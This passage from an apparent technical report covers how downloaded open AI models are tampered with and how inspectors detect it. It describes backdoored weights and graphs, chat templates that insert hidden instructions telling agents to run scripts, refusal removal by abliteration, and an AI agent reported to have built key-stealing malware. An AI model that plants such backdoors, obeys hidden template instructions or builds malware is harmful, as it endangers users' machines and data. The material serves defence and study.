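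Signed claims are most useful when a system rejects models that lack them. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends that producers issue signed claims about their models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an admission gate that checks such claims before a model enters an organisation's systems. Training claims cover the data, code, software versions and random seeds. Release claims cover the file's identity and format, any embedded code, security scan results and the permissions the model needs. Each set of claims includes the model's hash, so nobody can reuse the claims for a different file.

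The gate allows, blocks or quarantines the model. In one example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no identified signer and is in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines it and records what is missing, so the team can ask for a signature or convert the file to a safer format. Tan and colleagues have published a design and a test plan but no results yet. They acknowledge that such checks cannot fully detect subtle backdoors.

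Gates can also enforce other rules. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, describes a computing cluster that refused a model with a valid signature because of the licence listed in its bill of materials. Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, argues that the requirements for admission should depend on what the model can do once admitted. Brandes rates proof of identity from 0, for an address whose contents may change, to 3, for a fixed version backed by evidence such as a signature. The power a model receives is rated on a similar scale, and Brandes argues that an organisation should admit a model directly only if its identity score is at least as high as its power score. A model that can affect production systems would need a 3, while one in an isolated experiment could be admitted with a lower score.

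### False names and valid signatures

None of these checks helps a user who trusts the wrong name. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to make it state a chosen falsehood, and uploaded the result, PoisonGPT, to the Hub under the name EleuterAI, without the h. Zeng, Severi and colleagues recount in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) that PoisonGPT performed normally on standard benchmarks. A signature alone would not have exposed this, because the owner of the misspelled account could have signed the model under that name. The user would have had to insist on a signature from EleutherAI.

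Someone else can also take over a model's name. In 2025 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that when somebody deleted an account on the Hub, a stranger could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that still used the address would download the stranger's files, unless they required a particular hash. The researchers found such addresses in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues. An inspector who mistook a replacement for the official base model would compare every candidate with the wrong reference.

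Even the right publisher's systems can sign malicious files. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the first malicious releases came from the project's own release system and had valid attestations. The attackers then used a stolen access token to upload more releases, which had no attestations. This difference helped investigators work out how each batch got in, but checking the first batch's attestations would not have revealed a problem.

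Zeng and colleagues warn that an employee who can edit a model's weights before deployment could plant a backdoor. If the company then signs the model, the signature will cover the backdoor too. A company could also sign a merged model without noticing that one of the original models had stopped refusing harmful requests. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise hubs to show, before anyone downloads a model, where it came from and whether anyone has audited its weights.

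## What besides the weights can change how a downloaded model behaves?

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the text that reaches them, and the operations the computer performs with them. An attacker can change the text or the operations without changing any weights. An attacker can also put ordinary malware in the download, which can do damage even if the model works perfectly. In all these cases, subtracting the base model's weights from the candidate's may give zero everywhere. A signature over the whole package would protect the other parts too, but few uploaders sign their packages, so an inspector usually has to examine each part.

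### Code that runs during loading

Pickle files, which use the older format that safetensors was meant to replace, are the riskiest part of a download. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle file as a stack of instructions that Python runs to rebuild the saved data. Some instructions import a function, and others call it with arguments from the file. An ordinary checkpoint uses them to rebuild its tensors. A malicious one can import a built-in function that runs text as Python code and pass it a program, which runs as soon as someone loads the file.

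An inspector can list a pickle's instructions without running them and see which functions it imports. The Hub does this for every uploaded pickle and shows the imports beside the file. Deciding which imports are dangerous is harder. The Hub's tool, Picklescan, uses a blacklist of dangerous functions, according to a researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *hugging face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. A blacklist misses any dangerous function that isn't on it.

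The security company Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository, where it went undetected. The company explains in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that the file could make a user's computer fetch a different model from the internet and load that instead. Anyone analysing the weights in the repository would then have studied a different model from the one users were running. Hugging Face has proposed a stricter scanner that would flag every import not on a short list of permitted ones. The simplest defence is to accept only safetensors files, which contain no instructions.

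A repository with safetensors weights can still contain Python code for an unusual architecture. The configuration file points to this code, and Hugging Face's software runs it only if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`.

On 24 November 2026 the software security company JFrog found an account exploiting this option. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the account published a supposed Llama 3.2 fine-tune whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. Anyone who loaded the model with the option on would have run the program before the computer read any weights. An AI agent had built the model and tested it on its own machine, so the first keys the program stole belonged to the agent's operator. Five hours later the account, now renamed, published a second model without any weights, and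 the Hub displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

An inspector should therefore list every Python file in the repository, check the configuration for an `auto_map` entry, which links to them, and leave the option off. The standard software already supports Llama, so a Llama fine-tune that needs its own code is suspicious. If a new architecture does need custom code, somebody has to read it and pin the exact revision, because the uploader can change the code later. Brandes gives the highest possible power score to a model that runs such code in production.

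### Text that the user never sees

The chat template is also a small program, which runs before every reply. In a GGUF file the template is part of the metadata at the front, and in other formats it is usually in a separate file. Many programs run templates in a restricted environment where the template can't open files or execute commands, but it can still add text to the conversation, which is enough for an attack.

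Suppose a user asks "What is a hash?" An ordinary template marks where the user's message begins and ends. A malicious one can also insert text that looks like an instruction from the system's operator, such as to download and run a script. The chat window shows only the question. If the model is running as an agent with permission to execute commands, it may follow the inserted instruction. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, credits the company Pillar Security with demonstrating hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. Fogel and colleagues later tested the attack on 18 models and four programs for running them.

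Like any behavioural test, running a suspicious template on sample conversations can miss tampering, because the template may insert extra text only after a particular phrase. Reading the template works better, since it is usually short enough for a person to check every condition and piece of fixed text. An inspector can also compare it with the base model publisher's template, or ignore it and supply a trusted one.

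The tokenizer files are also worth comparing with the base model's. The software uses their table of numbered tokens to convert the prompt into numbers and the model's output back into text. If someone swapped the entries for "safe" and "unsafe", a user who typed "safe" would send the model the number for "unsafe", and the two words would be swapped in the reply too, even though the weights were unchanged. Fine-tuning often adds a few entries for new markers but rarely gives a reason to change existing ones, so an inspector can compare the tables entry by entry and ask for an explanation of any old entry that differs. The inspector can check the settings in the configuration file the same way.

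### Changes to the calculation

Most safetensors checkpoints contain only numbers, and the user's software determines what to do with them. Some other formats, including ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), also store the computation graph, the full list of operations and the connections between them. Companies often convert models to these formats so that the models run quickly on many kinds of machine. Someone who edits the graph can change the calculation without changing the trained weights.

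In the toy model, abliteration changed the layer's result from (8, 4) to (1, 4) by editing the weights. An edited graph could leave the weights unchanged and add an operation that removes the refusal direction from the layer's output only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The attacker would then get (1, 4) by using the phrase, while everyone else would get (8, 4).

In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) built a backdoor of this general type into two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Neither original model complied with any of the harmful requests in the test. With the trigger phrase, the altered Phi-3 complied with 62% of them and the altered Llama with 70%. Each reply took about 1.2% (roughly 5 milliseconds) longer, which few users would notice.

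A hash of the weights alone would not reveal the edit, nor would any test for signs of fine-tuning. Schulz and colleagues recommend that publishers hash or sign the entire graph, and that companies compare the graph they are running with a trusted copy. This comparison would show the operations and constants that the backdoor adds, although the researchers did not test it. If the publisher never released an official graph, the user can export one from the official weights instead of trusting a stranger's. When two graphs differ, someone still has to work out why, because ordinary optimization software also rearranges operations.

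### Bytes after the last tensor

A GGUF file begins with a header, the metadata and a table listing where each tensor starts and how long it is. The weights follow. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts the table lists, so an attacker can add an entire Windows program to the end of the file and the model will work as before.

An inspector can detect data added after the last tensor by comparing the file's total length with the length implied by the information at the front of the file. If the data section starts at byte 6,000,000 and the last tensor ends 4,500,000,000 bytes later, the file should be 4,506,000,000 bytes long, allowing for a little padding. A file 11 million bytes longer contains something other than the model. The test works even if the extra bytes are compressed, encrypted or disguised. Düzgün notes that safetensors files don't have this problem because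 the loading software rejects a file unless its declared tensors fill it exactly.

### The scan of November 2026

Düzgün, a researcher who publishes as Malspark, searched the whole Hugging Face Hub for malicious templates and trailing bytes. The scan on 26 November 2026 covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories. Of these, 226,310 had GGUF files, which held 2.56 petabytes of weights (Faisal, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026). Düzgün's program extracted 572,184 chat templates and analysed them without running them (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model*, 2026). It can check a model without downloading all of it, which probably explains how one researcher could cover so much.

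The scan found five malicious models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads in total by 27 November, when Düzgün published the results. The report's title calls these "2400+ Victims", but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that the number of downloads is not the number of people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, if any.

An account called Mir2k had uploaded two "uncensored" models with a Windows program appended after the last tensor. The program could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. The chat template instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of code for PowerShell, a Windows command tool, and the program ran only if the user copied and executed that line. The other account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of a small Qwen model. Whenever the latest message contained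 "What is", their template inserted a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on the 26th. Someone who inspected only the template on the 25th would have found nothing wrong, so KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) advises users to record the exact version and hash of a model they have checked, and to check every new version.

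Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, as KIberblick confirmed by querying the Hub's interface on 29 November. Faisal reports that they were disabled for breaching the content policy and had been downloaded 2,807 times in total by the 28th. Dobler (2026), in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, also reported the block. The Taiwanese national newspaper 自由時報 covered the scan in *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026), but the article relies on Düzgün's findings and doesn't test them.

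Disabling the repositories did not remove copies elsewhere. On 29 November one of the timdedid models was still available from Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified it without downloading it, because the hash Ollama listed for the file matched the one Düzgün had published.

Five malicious models amount to about one in 650,000 repositories, or one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files. These rates cover only the two techniques that Düzgün looked for, and only models that were online that day, which excludes JFrog's 13 repositories because they were no longer online. The scan does not estimate how many models have backdoors in their weights.

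### What the Hub's scanners cover

Hugging Face's defences mostly target conventional malware. According to its *Malware Scanning* in July 2026, the Hub checks every file each time someone uploads a change. It uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and also checks pickle imports. Cisco has announced that it will scan every public file with an updated version of ClamAV. The Hub also displays results from outside companies. JFrog's scanner tries to limit false alarms, because code inside a model file isn't always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes. Protect AI's scanner covers pickle, the Keras format and other exploits, according to Hugging Face.

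In November, however, KIberblick reported that the Hub's documentation limits virus scanning to files under 2 GB. Hugging Face may have changed the page since July. If the limit applies, it excludes many language models. Mir2k's larger model, for example, had 9 billion weights, which would take up about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight.

ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged none of the five models while they were online. Mir2k had compressed the program in one file, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. In the other file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. The timdedid models are even harder for antivirus programs to detect, because the attack consists of English sentences in a template. Pickle scanners don't help with either account's models,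 since GGUF files aren't pickles.

### How complete a file check can be

An inspector can often check a file's format exhaustively. The GGUF and safetensors specifications define what every byte is for, so a program can account for all of them and report any left over, without having to recognise malware. Replacing a template is more reliable than judging whether it is safe, because the attacker's version never runs. Düzgün's tool can rebuild a GGUF file with a clean template and no trailing bytes, without changing the weights.

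A file check can fail if the checking program interprets the file differently from the software that will load it. Python code can be too long or convoluted for a reader to be sure what it does, so refusing to run it is safer than reviewing it. Malware can also be hidden inside the declared tensors. In 2021, EvilModel showed that a program can be stored in the least significant digits of a model's weights, where it barely affects the model. A length check would not find this. But the hidden program does nothing until something extracts and runs it, so checking the remaining files might still find the code that would do that.

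Judgements about the behaviour encoded in the weights are much less certain. An inspector can read all 7 billion numbers in a model and still not know how it will respond to a particular phrase, because there is no specification of what each number does. Tests of weights produce scores and error rates. An inspector may be certain that a file contains only tensors and a known template but unsure whether those tensors contain a backdoor.

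### From the downloaded file to the running model

Even a correct verdict on the downloaded file may not apply to the model people end up using, because they often convert, compress or further train it. Each step changes the computation, usually slightly and by accident. A study cited by Schulz and colleagues ran a standard ONNX optimizer on more than 500 models that nobody had tampered with. About 9.2% of the optimizations caused a crash or produced an invalid model, and nearly 30% of the classification models changed in accuracy.

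Quantization makes larger changes to the weights. For example, rounding 0.44 and 0.46 to one decimal place gives 0.4 and 0.5, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 0.1. Such errors mostly cancel out across billions of weights, but an attacker can plan for them. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision but become harmful when quantized, and others that become harmful only after the new owner fine-tunes them on harmless data. In both cases, someone testing the original download would see a well-behaved model.

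Hardware can also change how a model behaves. For *Weight2Shell* (2026), researchers at the security company CertiK typed the same greeting into Codex, a coding tool with permission to run commands, while running its model on two different machines. When the model ran on a Mac, the Calculator app opened. When it ran on an NVIDIA A100, a graphics processor common in data centres, Codex only replied politely. The weight files on the two machines had identical hashes, and the model contained no check for the type of device. CertiK had trained the model to exploit a tiny difference in how the two machines handle certain numbers. This was a demonstration, and it doesn't show that anyone has used the method in an attack.

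An organisation should check the files before loading them, do its own conversion, and then inspect the converted model on the hardware that will serve it. CertiK also recommends auditing a model where it will run. For a 4-bit model on a Mac, this means testing the 4-bit file on the same type of Mac, with the template and software that users will have. To compare weights, the inspector can quantize the trusted base model with the same program and settings, then compare the two 4-bit files as well as the two originals. A company that serves a model on several kinds of processor has to test it on each.

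A model needs new tests whenever someone fine-tunes it again, makes a new quantized copy or moves it to different processors. Testing on the type of processor that will run the model removes one way for a backdoor to stay hidden, but the tester still has to send an input that triggers it.

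## Can a model's ancestry be read from its weights?

A file check can show that a download contains only tensors and a known template, but not which model the tensors came from. If the model card is missing or doubtful, an inspector can often work out the model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of well-known models. A fine-tune's weights are far more similar to its parent's than to those of a separately trained model.

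### How training preserves the starting point

A developer who trains a model from scratch first fills its matrices with random numbers. Training changes these numbers, but traces of the random start remain, such as the order of the hidden units. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units. A unit multiplies the residual stream by a row of weights to get a single number, then scales a column of weights by that number, and the layer adds the result back to the stream. Because the layer sums the contributions of all its units, swapping two units along with their rows and columns doesn't change the output. Training therefore doesn't favor any order, and the random start determines which unit learns which function. Unit 5 in one model has no more in common with unit 5 in a separately trained model than with that model's unit 5,000.

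Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so the units normally keep their positions. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) gives a more general argument. Training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors, so any aspect of the weights that can change without affecting the output, such as a rotation of the residual stream and every matrix connected to it, stays as it was in the parent. The argument is exact only for some training algorithms, which don't include the popular AdamW, but Zhang and Goldstein still found strong matches after trillions of tokens of further training.

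### A test with shuffled copies

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the two models began from independent random starts. The tester chooses a statistic that measures how alike the models are, such as the sum of the squared differences between their weights, then shuffles one model's hidden units many times and recalculates the statistic for each shuffled copy. If the null hypothesis is true, the original order should match the other model no better than the shuffled orders do. The p-value is the share of all orders, including the original, that match at least as well as the original.

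Suppose a layer in model A has four hidden units with one weight each, 9, 2, 5 and 1, and the same layer in model B has the weights 8, 3, 5 and 1. The squared differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 2. A's units can be put in 24 different orders, and swapping the first two, for example, raises the total to 72. Only the original order gives a total of 2 or less, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. Model C has the weights 3, 9, 6 and 2, and its squared differences from A add up to 87. Sixteen of the 24 orders give 87 or less, so the p-value is 16/24, or about 0.67, which is no evidence that A and C are related.

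A real layer has far too many possible orders to try them all, so the test uses random shuffles. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100. That isn't small enough for a large search, because an inspector who compared a candidate with 1,000 unrelated models at a threshold of 0.01 would expect about ten false matches.

Zhu and colleagues found a faster method that gives much smaller p-values. A program pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the partners' positions agree. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random order. Statisticians already know how this measurement varies for random orders, so the tester doesn't need shuffled copies. The tester then combines the results from all the layers.

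The researchers ran the tests on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the faster tests gave every related pair a p-value close to zero. Llemma, one of the related models, descends from Llama 2 but had a further 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of Llama 2's own training. Its p-value was still too small for the computer to represent. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the faster tests found no significant evidence that they were related, with p-values between 0.12 and 0.82. Comparing outputs worked less well. Code Llama's next-token predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models' predictions did.

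Someone can hide a model's origin from these tests by shuffling its units, which doesn't affect its behaviour. Zhu and colleagues designed a more robust test. In Llama-style layers, each hidden unit has two rows of input weights, and anyone who moves the unit has to move both. The test pairs the two models' units twice, first using the activations from one row and then those from the other, and checks whether the two pairings agree. In related models they agree even after a shuffle.

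This test doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were distributed much like p-values. It still recognised a Llama 2 fine-tune when the researchers replaced any one of its 32 feed-forward blocks (the parts that contain the hidden units) with a wider block trained from scratch to imitate the original. It also works on models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers Meta had probably kept.

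### Fingerprints from weights

A fingerprint condenses a model into a smaller set of numbers that a hub could store and compare with each new upload. HuRef, which Boyi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, multiplies certain weight matrices so that reordering the units doesn't change the result. For example, the row (2, 4) times the column (3, 5) is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. Swapping the units gives 4 × 5 + 2 × 3, which is also 26. Doubling the 2 and halving the 3 doesn't change the result either.

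Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared HuRef with several other methods on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. With a similarity of 0.5 or more counted as a match, HuRef found 93.9% of the related pairs and made no false matches. But it gave a similarity of only 0.02 between Llama 2 and Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens. Models made by pruning Llama 2 (removing parts of it) scored between 0.29 and 0.57. Code Llama's weights still carried a trace of Llama 2, which Zhu and colleagues' test found easily. Zhu and colleagues also describe ways to rewrite a model's weights that defeat HuRef without changing the model's output.

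*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how steeply the largest singular values of each weight matrix fall off, then compares how this steepness varies from layer to layer in different models. The method assigned 126 of 128 derived models to the right one of eight bases. However, it always picks the most similar base, even if the true parent isn't on the list. No single similarity threshold would separate derived models from separately trained ones, because Llama and Llama 2, which Meta trained separately, had a similarity of 0.92, while a merged model scored only 0.80 to 0.87 against its three parents.

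### Fingerprints from activations

*REEF* (2024) proposes comparing activations instead. The inspector runs both models on the same 200 prompts and, for each model, makes a table showing how similar its activations are for every pair of prompts. A measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA) then compares the two tables. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that reordering, rotating or rescaling the activations doesn't affect CKA. The two models can be different sizes.

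Unrelated models can also get high scores. Tang and colleagues found that REEF, with the same 0.5 threshold, classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related. The problem is partly statistical, because two sets of random numbers can score 0.976 when there are few prompts and thousands of activations for each. A corrected formula reduced that to 0.001, but seven unrelated models still averaged 0.69 with each other. Versions of the same models with random weights averaged 0.46, so training seems to make models more alike, perhaps because they learn from similar text.

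REEF did better in other evaluations. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) reports that REEF picked the right family in all 48 tests, but picking the best match doesn't require a threshold. Zhang and colleagues measured REEF scores of only 0.13 to 0.18 between Llama 2 and six unrelated models. The threshold can't explain that difference in scores, which may come from the prompts or from details of the calculation. An inspector should therefore test any implementation on known unrelated models before relying on its scores.

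Xu and Sheng use the refusal direction as a fingerprint. They average it over most of a model's layers and compare the result with the same average for each candidate parent. This matched all 76 derived models to the right family. Quantized copies scored at least 0.97, merges about 0.7 to 0.8, and independently trained models close to zero. Two models with their refusals removed scored about 0.5, and Xu and Sheng suggest such a drop could serve as a sign of tampering. But a pruned model scored only about 0.3 against its relatives, so a low score can have a harmless cause. The two altered models came from Llama 3, while the 8B base model on Xu and Sheng's list is Llama 3.1. If they were compared with that model, the difference between versions may explain part of the drop.

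Tang and colleagues propose measuring how much each layer changes the residual stream. Their method classified all 770 model pairs correctly. When they trained a model to evade it, the score fell sharply on the prompts used in that training but stayed above 0.5 on other prompts. The inspector therefore has to keep the test prompts secret.

| Method | What it needs | Reported result | What weakens it |
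|---|---|---|---|
| Faster independence tests (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights of two models with the same architecture | Found all 69 related pairs | Shuffling the units |
| HuRef | Weights of two models with the same width | Found 93.9% of related pairs, with no false matches (Tang and colleagues) | Long further training, pruning |
| REEF | Activations on about 200 prompts | Found all related pairs, but also matched all unrelated ones (Tang and colleagues) | Similarity between unrelated models |
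| Refusal directions (Xu and Sheng) | Activations on about 500 prompts | Matched 76 of 76 models to the right family | Pruning, refusal removal |
| Changes between layers (Tang and colleagues) | Activations on about 200 secret prompts | Classified all 770 pairs correctly | An attacker who knows the prompts |

Most of these results come from the researchers who designed each method. Zhang and Goldstein's method finds the rotation that best aligns two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, and calculates how likely such a good alignment would be by chance. They also report a perfect score for their method on a public benchmark, LeaFBench, where HuRef was 99.2% accurate and REEF 89.2%.

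### From related pairs to a family tree

Distances between weights can also help reconstruct a whole family. Suppose model M is at a distance of 2 from A and 3 from B, while A and B are 5 apart. Linking the closest pairs puts M between A and B. Distance is the same in both directions, so M could be the parent of both, or A could be the parent of M and M the parent of B. Zhu and colleagues' tests also can't show which of two models is the parent, or distinguish a parent and child from two siblings.

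Identifying which of two related models is the parent requires more than the distance between their weights. Horwitz and colleagues combined weight distances with metadata to build what Zhang and colleagues describe as an "atlas" of open models. Upload dates can suggest which model came first, although an uploader may have kept a model private for months. Some changes to the weights also show which model came first without any metadata. Each block of weights in a typical 4-bit copy contains at most 16 different values, so the copy is unlikely to be the parent of a full-precision model with millions of distinct values.

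### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many alternative feed-forward blocks and use only a few for each token. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI published a paper claiming that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Developers can convert an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying its feed-forward blocks and training further, which is called upcycling.

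Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, based the claim on the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens. They calculated the standard deviation, or spread, of the weights in each matrix and compared how this spread varied from layer to layer in different models. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927, whereas most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

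Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reports that HonestAGI also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* quotes the lab as acknowledging that it had drawn on other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. The notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, which it could have done without using Qwen's weights.

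The correlation is suggestive, but standard deviations are coarse evidence. Shuffling all the numbers in a matrix would leave its standard deviation unchanged, and similar designs or training methods might produce similar patterns. Some pairs within the Qwen family had correlations of up to 0.9. But a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled still resembled its parent, and the standard-deviation method was 99.6% accurate in Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark. Zhang and colleagues' singular-value method later gave Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B a similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.30 for an older Qwen model of the same size, but it also gave Llama and Llama 2, which are unrelated, a similarity of 0.92.

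Comparing individual units or embeddings would provide stronger evidence. If thousands of Pangu's hidden units matched Qwen's one by one, the match would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. It would contradict Huawei's account of independent training, but wouldn't show how much training Huawei had added or who had decided to use Qwen.

### Choosing a reference

An inspector can use the same methods to choose a reference. Suppose a medical model's card names Qwen2.5-7B as its base. The inspector obtains the official Qwen2.5-7B files, checks their hashes, and tests whether the two models are related. If they are, the inspector can measure the medical model's distance from both the base release and the instruction-tuned release, and use the closer one. The inspector should choose only among official releases, because the closest match on the whole Hub might be another altered copy. Choosing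 the wrong clean release makes a later comparison less sensitive, but using an altered reference can hide the tampering completely, as Hurtado found.

Failing to find a relative means only that the candidate didn't match any of the models tested. Its parent may be a company's unreleased model. The inspector then has no parent weights to subtract from the candidate's, though a published sibling may be a usable substitute.

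The candidate may also have learned from another model without inheriting its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs. If the new model starts from its own random weights, Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent, even though the new one may have learned unwanted behaviour from the other. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, however, started from Llama's weights and was trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1. Llama is therefore the right reference for a weight comparison, but some of the model's behaviour comes from DeepSeek-R1.

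A match with a well-behaved parent doesn't show that the candidate is safe. A good ancestry test should identify an abliterated copy of Gemma as a descendant of Gemma. The inspector still has to subtract Gemma's weights from the candidate's and work out how the difference affects the model's behavior.

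## Does the change in the weights show that refusals were removed?

The change in the weights often shows that refusals were removed, provided that they were removed by abliteration and the inspector has the genuine base model. Abliteration removes the same direction from many weight matrices, which leaves a distinctive pattern in the difference between the two models' weights. Some harmless edits leave nearly the same pattern, so a useful test has to measure more than how concentrated the change is.

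### Refusal as a direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a single refusal direction in each. Removing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. The researchers also proved that editing the weights has exactly the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs, so the edited file contains evidence of the change.

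Later research found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) identified groups of up to five perpendicular directions, any mixture of which controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague to answer. The directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, yet adding any of them made a model refuse more in almost the same way. Removing the safety direction ended most safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities.

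Removing one direction can disable most safety refusals, even though refusal involves several directions. Some people remove more than one. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares methods whose changes to a matrix range from rank one to rank 50, so an inspector can't assume that the weight difference will be rank one.

### What removal does to a matrix

Abliteration subtracts r(rᵀW), or a multiple of it, from a matrix W, where r is the refusal direction. The weight difference is a column, r, multiplied by a row, rᵀW, so it has rank one whatever the size of W.

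Hurtado measures this concentration with the rank-one energy share, E1 = σ₁²/Σσᵢ², where the σᵢ are the singular values of the weight difference and σ₁ is the largest. E1 is 1 if the whole change is a single piece, and 1/n if it consists of n equally strong pieces. Hurtado averages E1 over the attention output and feed-forward output matrices in roughly the middle third of the layers.

In the toy model from the first section, removing r = (1, 0) from W = [[3, 4], [1, 2]] gave the weight difference [[−3, −4], [0, 0]], for which E1 is 1.

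A harmless fine-tune could change the same matrix by [[0.8, −0.6], [0, 0]]. The only nonzero singular value is 1, so E1 is again 1. But the cosine between the removal's top row, (−3, −4), and W's top row is (−3 × 3 − 4 × 4)/(5 × 5) = −1, so the removal points in exactly the opposite direction to W's row. The harmless change is perpendicular to that row, because 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. A test that uses the base weights as well as the weight difference can distinguish the two changes, whereas E1 can't because it is calculated from the difference alone.

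The harmless numbers in this example were chosen to be perpendicular, but in a real model they are usually close to perpendicular anyway. Two random rows of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Fine-tuning isn't random, but Huang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning also produces changes nearly perpendicular to the corresponding base weights.

### The coupling audit

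In November 2026, Huang and colleagues published an audit that uses this opposition to the base weights. It needs no prompts or graphics processor and takes less than 15 seconds per model.

The program subtracts the base's weights from the candidate's and finds the output direction in which each matrix changed most. For that direction, it compares the row of changes with the row of base weights. The alignment score is 1 if the rows are exactly opposite, and 0 if they are perpendicular or point the same way. The strength of the edit doesn't affect the score. For example, removing half of the row (3, 4) changes it by (−1.5, −2), which has a cosine of −1 with the original, so the score is still 1.

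The program also checks whether the attention output matrix and the feed-forward output matrix in a layer changed along the same direction. Both add their results to the same residual stream, so someone who wants to remove a direction from the stream normally has to remove it from both. If fine-tuning changed the two matrices separately, there is no particular reason to expect the directions to match.

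Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward blocks, so the program places the blocks' weight differences side by side and analyses them as one wide matrix. Suppose two blocks each have a rank-one change with a squared strength of 25. If both changes affect the same output direction, the wide matrix has a single piece with a squared strength of 50, and E1 is 1. If they affect perpendicular directions, it has two pieces of 25 each, and E1 is 0.5. With N equally strong rank-one changes in mutually perpendicular directions, E1 is 1/N.

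Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B, using 32 blocks per layer. After refusal removal, the strongest piece accounted for 99.8% of the squared change in the wide matrix. When they instead gave each block its own rank-one change of the same overall size, the strongest piece accounted for 4.3%. Checking one block at a time would barely have distinguished the two cases, since E1 averaged 0.998 after refusal removal and 1 with the separate changes.

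The audit also measures how far a matrix's smallest singular value has fallen relative to the base model's. This helps detect tools that rescale the matrix's rows after removing a direction. Rescaling changes every row, so the weight difference no longer has one dominant piece and E1 can fall close to zero. But multiplying the rows by nonzero numbers can't restore the lost direction. The matrix still can't output anything in one direction, so its smallest singular value stays at or near zero. In the toy example, removal changes W's singular values from about 5.47 and 0.37 to 2.24 and 0.

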